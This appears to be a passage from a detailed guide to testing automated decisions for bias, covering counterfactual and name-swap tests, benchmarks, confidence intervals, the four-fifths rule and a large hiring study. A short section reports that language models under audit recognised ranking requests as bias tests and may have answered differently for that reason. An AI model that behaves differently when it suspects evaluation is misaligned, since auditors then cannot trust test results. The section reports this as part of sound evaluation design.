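A flip test checks the second claim directly.

1. Collect a set of applications and record the model's output for each.
2. Copy each application and change only the attribute, or a signal of it such as the first name.
3. Run the copies through the model with the same settings.
4. Count the decisions that changed, separately for each direction, and measure how far the scores moved.
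5. Run some unchanged copies too, because a language model can answer the same request differently on different occasions.

If the lender's model never receives the applicant's group, it passes the flip test perfectly, because changing the group on all 2,000 applications changes none of the decisions. The model can still have all the gaps in approval rates, error rates and predictive values found in the lending example.

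Conversely, the lender can fail the flip test because it equalised the true positive rates. Suppose it uses a lower threshold for Group B so that good applicants in both groups have the same chance of a loan. Anyone whose score falls between the two thresholds then gets a loan only if they belong to Group B.

The tester should report changes in both directions separately because they can cancel out. If changing the group turns 30 loan approvals into denials and 30 denials into approvals, the approval rate stays the same even though the attribute affected 60 decisions.

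### Auditing individual hiring decisions

Flip tests can also identify decisions that a person should review. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) trained a simple model on US census records to stand in for hiring software. The model "advanced" people it predicted would earn more than $50,000, and its inputs included sex, race and whether the person was over 40. Barach then reran the model on a test set of 14,653 people, with those three inputs set to the values of the supposedly favoured groups for everyone.

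The test, which was meant to treat everyone as a member of the favoured groups, changed 8.0% of the decisions. Only 0.9% of decisions went from rejection to approval, so the other 7.1% must have gone from approval to rejection, which is odd for such a test. Age is a likely reason. Barach coded people over 40 as disadvantaged because US employment law protects them. But older workers tend to earn more, so a model that predicts income would usually favour them.

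The test was still useful for finding people the model had harmed. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest change in score found 55% of the rejections that would have been approvals. Reviewing the same number of decisions chosen by group membership found 6% of them.

Barach also tried replacing every decision that changed when the attribute was flipped with the result from the flipped version. The impact ratio rose from 0.08 to 0.45 for sex and from 0.39 to 0.58 for race. By the paper's figures, this would also have cut the share of people advanced from 12.8% to 6.6%, so much of the improvement probably came from rejecting people whom the model had favoured. A large gap remained because education and working hours, which Barach treated as legitimate inputs, are correlated with sex and race.

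### Feature attribution

Feature attribution divides a model's output for one person among the inputs. The AI Verify chart uses SHAP, a popular method based on game theory. SHAP measures how much the prediction changes when each input's value is added to those already known, averaged over every order in which the values could be added. If the model is a simple weighted sum, an input's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average.

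Suppose a lender starts with a score of 0.30, adds 0.06 for every €10,000 of income and subtracts 0.10 for membership of Group B. The average applicant earns €50,000 and half of the applicants are in Group B, so the average score is 0.55. An applicant in Group B who earns €60,000 scores 0.56. Income contributes +0.06 and group membership contributes −0.05, which add up to the 0.01 difference from the average.

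The lender's threshold is 0.60, so it refuses this person. If they were in Group A, they would score 0.66 and be approved. Another applicant in Group B earns €30,000 and scores 0.38. Changing that person's group raises the score only to 0.48, so the lender refuses them either way. The group contributes −0.05 in both cases, but changing it would reverse only the first decision.

Barach found that this problem can make attribution misleading as a measure of bias. An earlier version of the method ranked decisions by the share of the total attribution that came from protected attributes. If the tester picked one decision that the attributes had changed and one that they hadn't, the changed decision had the higher share only about 27% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

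The size of a contribution also depends on the point of comparison. The group contributes −0.05 compared with the average applicant but −0.10 compared with a member of Group A. A chart like AI Verify's hides the direction of a contribution because it shows absolute values. A long bar for gender shows that gender affects the scores, but not whether men or women benefit.

Proxies are a more serious limit. If the lender replaces the group with a district that carries the same information, the group's bar disappears from the chart while the decisions stay the same. The district's bar grows, but its length doesn't show whether the district affects the decisions for a good reason or only because it stands in for the group.

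### Comparing explanations across groups

Some researchers use attribution to test whether a model reaches its predictions in the same way for different groups. In *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) explain each prediction twice, comparing the person first with the average member of one group who had the same true outcome, and then with the average member of the other group. They count the model as procedurally unfair if the two explanations differ a lot. They also penalise such differences during training, which on the German credit data cut their measure of the differences from 0.190 to 0.066 without reducing accuracy.

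Across 140 trained models, differences in error rates explained only about 6% of the variation in this measure. A tester who has checked separation therefore knows little about how the explanations will compare.

It's less clear that the measure detects unfair reasoning. The person's file stays the same throughout, so this isn't a flip test, despite the word "counterfactual". In a weighted sum, each input's contribution depends on the difference between the person's value and the group's average. If average incomes differ between groups, the explanations will usually differ too, even if the model doesn't have group membership as an input and applies the same formula to everyone.

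### Counterfactual fairness

A flip test changes a person's group but not their income. But their income might have been different if employers had always treated them as a member of the other group. To account for this, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, defined a decision as counterfactually fair if it would be the same in a world where the person had belonged to a different group and everything that depends on the group had changed accordingly.

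The definition needs a causal graph, in which an arrow means that one thing influences another. A simple graph for lending has three variables:

A (group) → X (income) ← U (everything else that affects income)

The lender sees A and X but not U. It calculates its decision, Ŷ, from what it sees. The decision is counterfactually fair if, for every applicant and every possible decision y:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

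Here a is the person's actual group, a′ is another group, and A←a′ means setting the group to a′ and updating everything that depends on it in the causal graph.

For example, half of Group A earn €50,000 and half earn €40,000. In Group B, half earn €40,000 and half €30,000. The lender approves everyone who earns at least €45,000. Suppose discrimination by employers lowers the income of everyone in Group B by €10,000. To test the refusal of an applicant from Group B who earns €40,000, the tester takes three steps:

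1. Work out U from the facts. Without the loss, this person would earn €50,000.
2. Set the person's group to A.
3. Recalculate the income, which is now €50,000, and apply the lender's rule.

The lender would have approved this person, so its rule is not counterfactually fair. The rule passes the flip test, because the lender also refuses someone in Group A with an income of €40,000.

The lender could satisfy the definition by adding €10,000 to the income of everyone in Group B before applying its cut-off. It would then fail the flip test, because an applicant from Group B with €40,000 would lose the loan if the tester changed only the group. Treating people differently by group may also cause legal problems.

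Kusner and colleagues give a case in which leaving out the attribute makes a model less fair. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone will overcharge people of that race. If the insurer also includes race in its model, it can separate the effect of race on colour preference from the effect of aggression.

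### What counterfactual fairness assumes

The tester has to assume that the graph contains the right arrows and that no hidden factor influences both group and income. They also have to assume an equation for how the group affects each person's income, and they can't confirm that equation from the data.

The example's assumption that everyone in Group B loses €10,000 might be wrong. Perhaps those who would have earned €50,000 lose €20,000, and those who would have earned €40,000 lose nothing. Group B would still have the same incomes, half €30,000 and half €40,000. But the applicant with €40,000 would be refused in either group, and the wronged applicant would be the one with €30,000. Both equations fit the data perfectly, so the tester couldn't learn from any amount of data which person to compensate. Kusner and colleagues accept that even experiments couldn't settle the choice, and say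 that testers should treat their causal models as provisional.

The definition can also make predictions less accurate. Kusner and colleagues predicted the first-year grades of 21,790 US law students. They thought race and sex had influenced every score in the data, so they could not use any score directly. One fair model estimated each student's underlying "knowledge", which they assumed to be unrelated to race and sex. Another used the part of each score that race and sex did not predict. These models' typical errors were 5% to 6% larger than those of a model that used all the data.

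Researchers disagree about how much counterfactual fairness adds to a requirement of equal selection rates. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt, 2022) argues that any counterfactually fair model also has equal selection rates, and that a trivial change makes any model with equal selection rates counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) replies that equal rates are not enough, because several causal models can explain the same data and a decision rule may be fair under only some of them.

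The lending example supports Silva. Suppose the lender approves the better-paid half of each group, so both approval rates are 50%. This rule is counterfactually fair if everyone in Group B loses €10,000, but not if only some of them lose €20,000, because the approved applicant from Group B with €40,000 would have earned the same in Group A and been refused. Rosenblatt's result is still a useful warning that a lender adopting counterfactual fairness under a graph like this one will have to equalise approval rates, even when the groups repay at different rates.

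### The objection that nobody can change race or sex alone

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that the causal approach misunderstands what race and sex are. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To say that sex causes an outcome in a causal graph is to say that the outcome would change if somebody changed sex and nothing else, at least in principle.
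2. This requires modularity, which means that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism and changing one leaves the others as they were.
3. Sex is a social category, and many of the things that the graph treats as its effects are part of what makes someone a woman or a man in a given society.
4. Nobody can change a category while leaving its own parts as they were.
5. The graph therefore can't isolate the effect of sex in the sense that matters for discrimination.

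Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The gap arose because women tended to apply to more competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. A standard causal analysis separates the direct effect of sex on admission from its indirect effect through the choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the social pattern behind that choice is part of what it means to be a woman in that society, so removing it leaves only a physical trait.

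Kusner and colleagues had already answered an older form of the objection, which held that race and sex can't be causes at all. They treat "changing race" as shorthand for a set of specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. For example, a researcher can change the race an employer perceives by changing the name on a job application. This defends the experiment but narrows the conclusion. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could accept that the name affected the employer and still deny that the experiment captured everything wrong with the hiring process.

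Another reply is to change the attribute together with the features linked to it, as *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) proposes. The tester then has to decide which features to change. A Group A version of an applicant might have a higher income, live in another district and have gone to a different school. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues more generally that counterfactual fairness has no clear meaning until the tester chooses which imagined worlds to consider and what counts as close to the real world.

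The dispute is about whether an organisation discriminates only when it reacts to a sign of someone's group, or also when it acts on the disadvantages that society has attached to that group. The objection is much weaker against a flip test than against a causal graph of society, because a tester can change one entry in a file. But the tester should report the result as the effect of changing that entry, for example that changing the recorded sex altered 12 decisions in 2,000, and not as the total effect of being a woman.

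### Three layers of testing for language models

Language models complicate these tests because there is often no single right reply. Chhun and colleagues add that users rarely state which group they belong to, although a model may pick it up from their dialect or phrasing. The harm also depends on how people use the text. A stereotype in a marketing draft has very different consequences from one in a summary of a loan file. Chhun and colleagues describe three layers of testing taken from other researchers' work.

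- **Internal representation.** The tester looks for information about sensitive attributes, and stereotyped associations with them, in the numbers that the model uses internally. One method is to train a simple classifier to read a person's gender from those numbers. This requires access that a bank using another company's model usually lacks.
- **Behaviour.** The tester sends the model varied prompts, including long, multilingual and deliberately awkward ones, and compares its replies.
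- **Effect on decisions.** The tester applies the ordinary fairness metrics to the decisions that people or software make with the model's help.

They suggest combining the layers. A model may behave well on every prompt in a test and still contain associations that affect its replies to other prompts. But finding such an association inside the model doesn't show that it harms anyone. They also warn against relying on a second language model to judge the replies, since it may share the first one's biases.

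### Name-swap tests

A name-swap test is a flip test for language models. The tester gives a model two copies of a résumé or loan file that differ only in the applicant's name, then compares the decisions. Economists have sent employers such pairs of applications for decades.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They wrote fictitious candidate profiles for 6,006 real US job advertisements and gave each model 24,024 pairs of profiles, with a distinctively Black name on one profile and a distinctively White name on the other. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

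The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, returned yes for only the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and for only the Black-sounding name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points found in a large experiment with human employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, while most later models favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, though only one model represents the older generation.

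The gaps understate how often the name changed the answer, because many of the differences cancelled out. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave different answers in 5.8% of the pairs, and Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest gap in favour of Black-sounding names, did so in about 15%. Some differences may be due to the particular name rather than the race it suggests.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. They used 12 basic files for each field and gave each file 40 different names. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applicants. None of the 36 planned contrasts between racial or gender groups was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the models shortlisted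 about 56% of applicants overall, and shortlisted Black applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than White ones (margin of error from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more).

In ratings for hiring, applicants with Black-sounding names scored an average of 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction. When the models ranked applicants, the order in which they were listed mattered at least as much as race. The first person listed gained 0.11 places on average, so a tester who always listed the White applicant first could mistake the effect of list order for an effect of race.

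These results are stronger evidence for hiring than for the other fields. After adding more hiring tests, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a ranking penalty for Black applicants of more than 0.052 places. In lending and triage, the ranking tests could have missed larger effects. *AgentFairBench* (2026), the source of the triage files, acknowledges another problem with them. Triage decides who goes first and doesn't turn patients away, so a yes-or-no decision fits it badly, and experts agreed with only 67% of the benchmark's triage labels.

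### Models that recognise the test

When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models to rank four identical files with different names, the models always returned a tie. They afterwards asked the models what the request had been for, and 89% of the time the models described it, unprompted, as a test of fairness or bias.

The models may have tied these applicants because they were being tested for bias, or simply because the applicants were equally qualified. The models also tied every set in which the files differed only by a hobby or neighbourhood, which fits the second explanation. Either way, a tie between otherwise identical files reveals little about how a model will rank real applicants, who are never identical. The researchers therefore also used files of varying quality, rotated so that each race had each level of quality equally often. The models' responses identified these sets as bias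 tests unprompted only 2% of the time, and the ranking results above come from these sets.

### Names, wording and other cues

A name is only one signal of a person's group, and it can also suggest class or nationality. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises a study in which Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on models' replies. The choice of cue could affect both the size and direction of the apparent bias.

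Adding several cues at once makes a résumé more realistic but the result harder to interpret. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Work history, education and skills stayed the same. The female versions had women's names, titles and pronouns, but also words such as "empathetic" where the male versions had words such as "decisive". Five models, most of them older, estimated salaries that were 0.98% to 2.82% higher on average for the male versions.

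That range mixes the effect of gender with the effect of the adjectives. To separate them, the researchers varied the two independently in 300 of the résumés. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptive words accounted for the rest. A tester who wants to know only whether the model reacts to gender should keep the descriptive words the same. But if real applicants, or the people who recommend them, describe men and women differently, the wording is a proxy for gender and is worth testing too.

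The models in this experiment favoured men, while most of those that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women. The two tests used different models and different tasks. In one, the models estimated a salary, and in the other they chose whom to interview.

A language model may also influence a decision without making it. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of résumés with different names. The facts stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language varied slightly with the name, mostly in the summaries with the most extreme wording. In a simulated hiring process, this made decisions less stable without consistently harming one group, so a comparison of average selection rates might miss the effect.

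### Realistic prompts

Many name-swap tests use short, simple prompts, whereas a company may add its own instructions and background. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that these additions can change the result. They tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using IT workers' résumés and four different instructions not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the models showed little bias. They then added context such as the company's name, its location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With this context, differences in interview rates reached 12%, always in favour of Black over White candidates and women over men.

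Removing names didn't solve the problem. The researchers added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés, using two historically Black colleges and two mostly White ones of similar standing. The models inferred race from the college and became biased. The justifications in their written reasoning sounded neutral, so someone who read only those would have missed the bias.

Karvonen and Marks also used the internal layer to reduce the bias. They measured the average difference in a model's internal numbers between prompts about Black and White people, and between prompts about men and women. They then moved those numbers to the midpoint while the model assessed each résumé. This kept the gaps below 2.5%, and usually below 1%. It also reduced the bias caused by the colleges, which suggests the model had been reacting to race and not just to the colleges' reputations.

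The newer models Vohra and Ravikiran tested may be less biased, but they used minimal prompts, so their results don't show what those models would do with a company's full instructions. An employer should run name-swap tests with the exact prompt it plans to use, and repeat them when the prompt or the model changes.

### Questions with a known answer

Another kind of test uses questions that have a single right answer. The best-known example is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2021. It has more than 58,000 multiple-choice questions about stereotypes based on age, disability, race, religion and other attributes.

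Each question comes in two versions. In the first, the text doesn't contain the answer. For example, it might describe a 25-year-old and a 78-year-old visiting a bank, followed by the question of which one struggled with the app. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. The second version adds the missing fact, such as that the older customer set up the app in a minute and the younger one needed help. The model should now name the younger customer, even though that goes against the stereotype.

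The score is based on the answers that name a person, and equals twice the share that match the stereotype, minus one. It is zero if half match and one if all do. For questions without enough information, the tester multiplies this score by the share of wrong answers. Suppose a model correctly answers "can't tell" to 900 of 1,000 such questions and names someone in the other 100, following the stereotype 80 times. The first step gives 0.6, and multiplying by the 10% error rate gives 0.06.

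A good score shows that a model can avoid certain stereotypes in short puzzles, but not how it will rate a loan file, where it can't answer "can't tell" and the question contains no stereotype. The test questions are also public, so developers may have trained their models on them.

### When groups should be treated differently

Flip tests and many bias benchmarks score models higher for ignoring group membership, but sometimes the correct answer depends on it. For example, a church may require its priest to share its religion, but a bank can't set a religious requirement for its cashiers, so a model that gives the same answer in both cases is wrong about one of them.

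Angelina Wang and colleagues published a set of tests for this in 2025, with eight benchmarks and about 16,000 questions. Some questions concern facts, such as what the law allows, and others concern values. A good answer distinguishes between groups for only some of the questions. The researchers measured how often a model drew a distinction when it should have, and how often the distinctions it drew were justified. They needed both because a model could do well on the first measure by treating groups differently every time.

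Models that did almost perfectly on existing fairness tests did much worse on these tests. Some common methods for reducing bias, such as telling the model to avoid it, made the results worse by encouraging the model to treat everyone the same. A bank that tells its chatbot to avoid bias should therefore check that the chatbot still tells customers about services meant for particular groups, such as help for people with disabilities.

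## When a measured gap counts as bias

The lender in the running example approves 90% of the good applicants in Group A and 80% of those in Group B. Before a tester calls this 10-point gap bias, they need to judge whether it is real or due to chance, whether it is large enough to matter, and whether they measured it at the right level, such as a single job or a whole company.

### Could the gap be chance?

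The lender's 2,000 applicants are a sample of all the people who might have applied. A different 2,000 would have produced slightly different figures, even with the same model. A 95% confidence interval shows how much this chance variation could have affected the result. If the tester drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap.

The tester first calculates the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the gap. Here n is the number of good applicants in each group:

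standard error = √[TPR_A × (1 − TPR_A)/n_A + TPR_B × (1 − TPR_B)/n_B]

For the lender, the standard error of the gap is √(0.9 × 0.1/700 + 0.8 × 0.2/400), or 2.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap. If it doesn't include zero, the gap is statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning a gap this large would be unusual if the true rates were equal.

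| | Good applicants approved, Group A | Good applicants approved, Group B | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All applicants** | 630 of 700 | 320 of 400 | 10 points | 5.5 to 14.5 points |
| **A tenth of the applicants** | 63 of 70 | 32 of 40 | 10 points | −4 to 24 points |

With all the applicants, the tester can be fairly confident that the model correctly identifies a smaller share of the good applicants in Group B. With a tenth as many, the measured gap is the same, but the true gap could plausibly be zero, slightly in Group B's favour, or more than twice the measured one. The width of the interval depends on the number of good applicants, so a lender with thousands of applicants can still have a very imprecise estimate of a group's true positive rate if few people in that group would repay.

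The formula works poorly when groups are very small or rates are close to 0% or 100%. The software by Smith and colleagues uses an alternative called the bootstrap. The computer draws a new set of applicants at random from the file, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the gap. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results can serve as the interval.

Neither method accounts for incorrect labels. The interval above also assumes the tester knows how many refused applicants would have repaid. If the lender had to estimate that number, the true uncertainty is larger.

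### Why "no significant difference" is not evidence of fairness

The lender's model is the same in both cases, but a tester who saw only the smaller sample would report no significant difference between the groups, because that sample has too few people to detect one.

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real gap. If the true gap is 10 points, a test on all the lender's applicants has a 99% chance of finding it significant, but a test on a tenth of them has only a 28% chance.

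Before relying on a negative result, a tester should therefore work out the smallest gap the test could have detected. By convention, this is the gap the test would find 80% of the time, which is roughly 2.8 standard errors. It is about six points for the full sample and more than 20 for the small one. Finding no significant difference in the small sample is thus only weak evidence against a gap of 20 points or less.

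In the intensive-care model that Smith and colleagues tested, for example, neither positive predictive value nor accuracy differed significantly between the sexes. The interval for the difference in positive predictive value ran from 21 points lower for women to 13 points higher, so a flag could be considerably less reliable for one sex. The interval for accuracy ran only from five points lower for women to three points higher, so only the accuracy result is good evidence that the gap is small.

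A minimum group size helps only a little, because the size a group needs depends on the gap the tester wants to detect. Chhun and colleagues note that people sometimes cite 30 as a rule of thumb, but that it doesn't guarantee a valid result. For example, if a tester compared 30 good applicants from a small group with the 700 in Group A, they could reliably detect only a gap of more than about 20 points.

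### Testing many groups at once

Testing more groups creates the opposite problem. At the 5% level, a test of a perfectly fair model has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Chhun and colleagues point out that a tester who examines 20 subgroups has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, because the chance of avoiding any is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. With the 60 combinations of ethnic category, sex and age band described earlier, that chance would rise to 95%. These figures assume that the tests are independent.

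Statisticians correct for this using each test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the measured one if no real difference existed. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% limit by the number of tests, so each of 20 tests would need a p-value of 0.0025 or less. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it can miss many real gaps.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.0025, the second with 0.005, the third with 0.0075 and so on. They then find the last p-value within its limit and report that gap and all those ranked before it. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03, and the other 16 are above 0.05. The tester would report three gaps under Benjamini-Hochberg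 but only one under Bonferroni.

Either correction reduces the power of each test, which is already low for small groups. Adding dozens of unimportant comparisons therefore makes it harder to find a gap in the important ones. Testers can instead name a few main comparisons in advance and use the rest to look for possible problems, which they then check on new data.

### Variation between training runs

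Training a model twice on the same data can produce different results, because training often involves random elements, such as the model's starting values and the order of the training data. Suppose the lender trains its model ten times and measures gaps ranging from six to 13 points. Applicants deal only with the version the lender uses, so that version's gap matters most to them. But the spread shows how much the gap could change when the lender retrains the model.

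Choosing the version with the smallest gap can be a sensible way for the lender to reduce bias. But part of that version's advantage is probably luck in the test data, so the lender should measure its gap again on other applicants.

Chhun and colleagues recommend that financial firms include three things in every fairness analysis:

- A confidence interval for each metric, with the method used to calculate it.
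- The variation between several training runs, if the firm trained the model itself.
- The smallest gap the test could have detected, for each group where it found no significant difference.

The third would probably change the most reports, because it stops a firm from presenting a lack of data as a good result.

### The four-fifths rule

A gap can be real but too small to matter. The best-known standard for how large a gap must be to matter is the four-fifths rule, from US guidelines on how employers select staff. Four federal agencies issued the guidelines in August 1978, according to *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against discrimination at work.

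The rule uses the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. The wording in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) covers groups defined by race, sex or ethnicity:

- If a group's rate is less than four-fifths (80%) of the highest rate, federal enforcement agencies will generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for a substantial disadvantage in selection.
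- If the rate is more than four-fifths of the highest, they generally will not.
- A smaller difference may still be adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer's actions discouraged a particular group from applying.
- A larger difference may not be adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruitment has brought in an unusual pool of women or minority candidates.

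People often leave out the last two points when they quote the rule. An employer with a ratio of 0.85 may still have discriminated, and one with a ratio of 0.75 may not have.

In June 2026, the Justice Department told the EEOC that its guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its interpretive guidelines, effective January 2027, and that other agencies could continue to apply them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Many testers also use the 0.8 ratio outside employment, including in US finance, and could keep doing so as a matter of policy.

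### What the ratio misses

Suppose a lender approves 95% of one group and 80% of another. The impact ratio is 0.84, above the 0.80 threshold, so the lender passes. But it refuses 5% of the first group and 20% of the second, so people in the second group are four times as likely to be refused. The lender could cut the second group's approval rate to 76%, making refusal almost five times as likely, before the ratio reached the threshold. Chhun and colleagues make the same point about consumer credit, where a lender with an average approval rate of about 95% would be very unlikely to fail.

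The rule has the opposite fault when few people are selected. If an employer hires 5% of one group and 3% of another, the ratio is 0.60, although the gap is only two percentage points. With 200 applicants in each group, the employer hires ten people from one group and six from the other.

The same problem arises if a tester applies the 0.8 threshold to other metrics. The original lender's true positive rates are 90% for Group A and 80% for Group B, a ratio of 0.89, so it would pass. Yet it refuses 20% of good applicants in Group B, twice the 10% it refuses in Group A. A tester who uses ratios should calculate them for the unfavourable outcome too.

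The main alternatives are the absolute gap in percentage points and a significance test. A common test for selection rates divides the gap by its standard error, calculated as if both groups had the same underlying rate. The result is called z, and a value of at least 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The three measures can disagree:

| Selection rates | Applicants in each group | Impact ratio | Gap | z |
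|---|---|---|---|---|
| **95% and 80%** | 1,000 | 0.84 | 15 points | 10.1 |
| **60% and 45%** | 40 | 0.75 | 15 points | 1.3 |
| **5% and 3%** | 200 | 0.60 | 2 points | 1.0 |
| **50.2% and 50%** | 1,000,000 | 0.996 | 0.2 points | 2.8 |

The first case passes the four-fifths rule but is the clearest evidence of a serious gap. The gap in the last case is statistically significant, but few people would call it unfair. A significance test shows whether chance could plausibly explain a gap, not whether the gap matters, and with enough applicants almost any difference becomes significant.

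The absolute gap is the easiest measure to convert into a number of people. A 15-point gap means that 15 more of every 100 people in the lower-rate group would have been selected at the other group's rate. But a two-point gap means something different when an employer hires 5% of applicants than when it hires 50%. It makes sense to report both rates, the gap with its interval, and the ratio, since all are easy to calculate.

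### Should there be a fixed threshold?

A fixed threshold helps an agency decide which of thousands of employers to examine. It also lets employers predict what will attract attention, and makes it harder for an organisation to decide that a gap is acceptable after seeing its own results.

Chhun and colleagues accept that the four-fifths rule was meant as a simple warning, but say it has no robust scientific basis. They also report broad agreement among researchers that no single threshold can separate fair from unfair models in every context. The right threshold depends on the size of the groups, their base rates and the purpose of the model. Chhun and colleagues recommend that firms consider the size of the gap, its statistical reliability and its practical effects, and check whether the conclusion changes with different groupings or thresholds.

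Any cut-off also separates very similar cases. If an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio of selection rates is 0.80, and selecting one fewer woman would put it below the threshold. A company may also adjust its model until the ratio reaches 0.81 and then stop looking for problems.

But a contextual judgement leaves a lot of discretion to the organisation, which usually has an interest in finding its model fair. The objections to a threshold are much weaker when it is used to trigger an investigation than when it is used as a pass mark, as long as the tester can also investigate gaps too small to trigger one.

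### How averaging hides opposite gaps

Even a precise measurement of a large sample can mislead if it combines decisions that should be separate. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a screening tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented figures, and 500 Black and 500 White applicants for each job, the results might look like this:

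| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warehouse job** | 300 (60%) | 200 (40%) | 0.67 |
| **Finance job** | 200 (40%) | 300 (60%) | 0.67 |
| **Both jobs** | 500 (50%) | 500 (50%) | 1.00 |

The tool fails the four-fifths rule for both jobs, against White applicants in the warehouse and against Black applicants in finance, even though the combined selection rates are equal. Its preference for Black applicants in the warehouse does not help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance.

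Combining data can also create a gap, as in the Berkeley admissions figures, where women had a lower admission rate overall but not within departments. It is usually best to test among people competing for the same thing, such as a particular job. However, separate tests have less statistical power because their samples are smaller, and running more of them requires a correction for false alarms. The overall figures are still worth reporting because they can show that one group mostly applies for, or is directed towards, the jobs with the lowest selection rates.

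### A study of 4 million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) showed how much the level of analysis can matter. The study used records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for employers. The data covered 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could ask for confidential information to be removed but could not veto the research.

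Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, the models recommended 58% of a position's applicants. The researchers treated the rest as rejected, because each position received about 2,400 applications on average and employers were unlikely to review them all.

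Researchers from pymetrics had previously combined the results for all positions and found no gap that would prompt scrutiny under US employment law. Bommasani and colleagues did the same and also found no such gap. The combined recommendation rates were 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for White applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

They then tested each position separately, because adverse impact is assessed job by job under US guidelines. A position counted as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96, with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction for the number of positions. They included only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race.

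| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommended, all positions combined** | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| **Positions tested** | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| **Positions with adverse impact against the group** | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| **Share of the group's applications that went to those positions** | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

About 26% of applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people went to positions with adverse impact against their group. These shares are higher than the shares of positions because the affected positions attracted more applications than average from those groups. Positions with more applications were more likely to produce a statistically significant result, so the test may have missed similar gaps in some smaller ones. Stanford HAI's summary describes the 26% and 15% as shares of applicants,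 but the paper gives them as shares of applications. Among applicants, 31% of Black people and 19% of Asian people applied to at least one such position.

If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most-selected racial group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward, or about 40,800 in total. These are the numbers needed to close the whole gap, not just to raise the lower rates to four-fifths of the highest.

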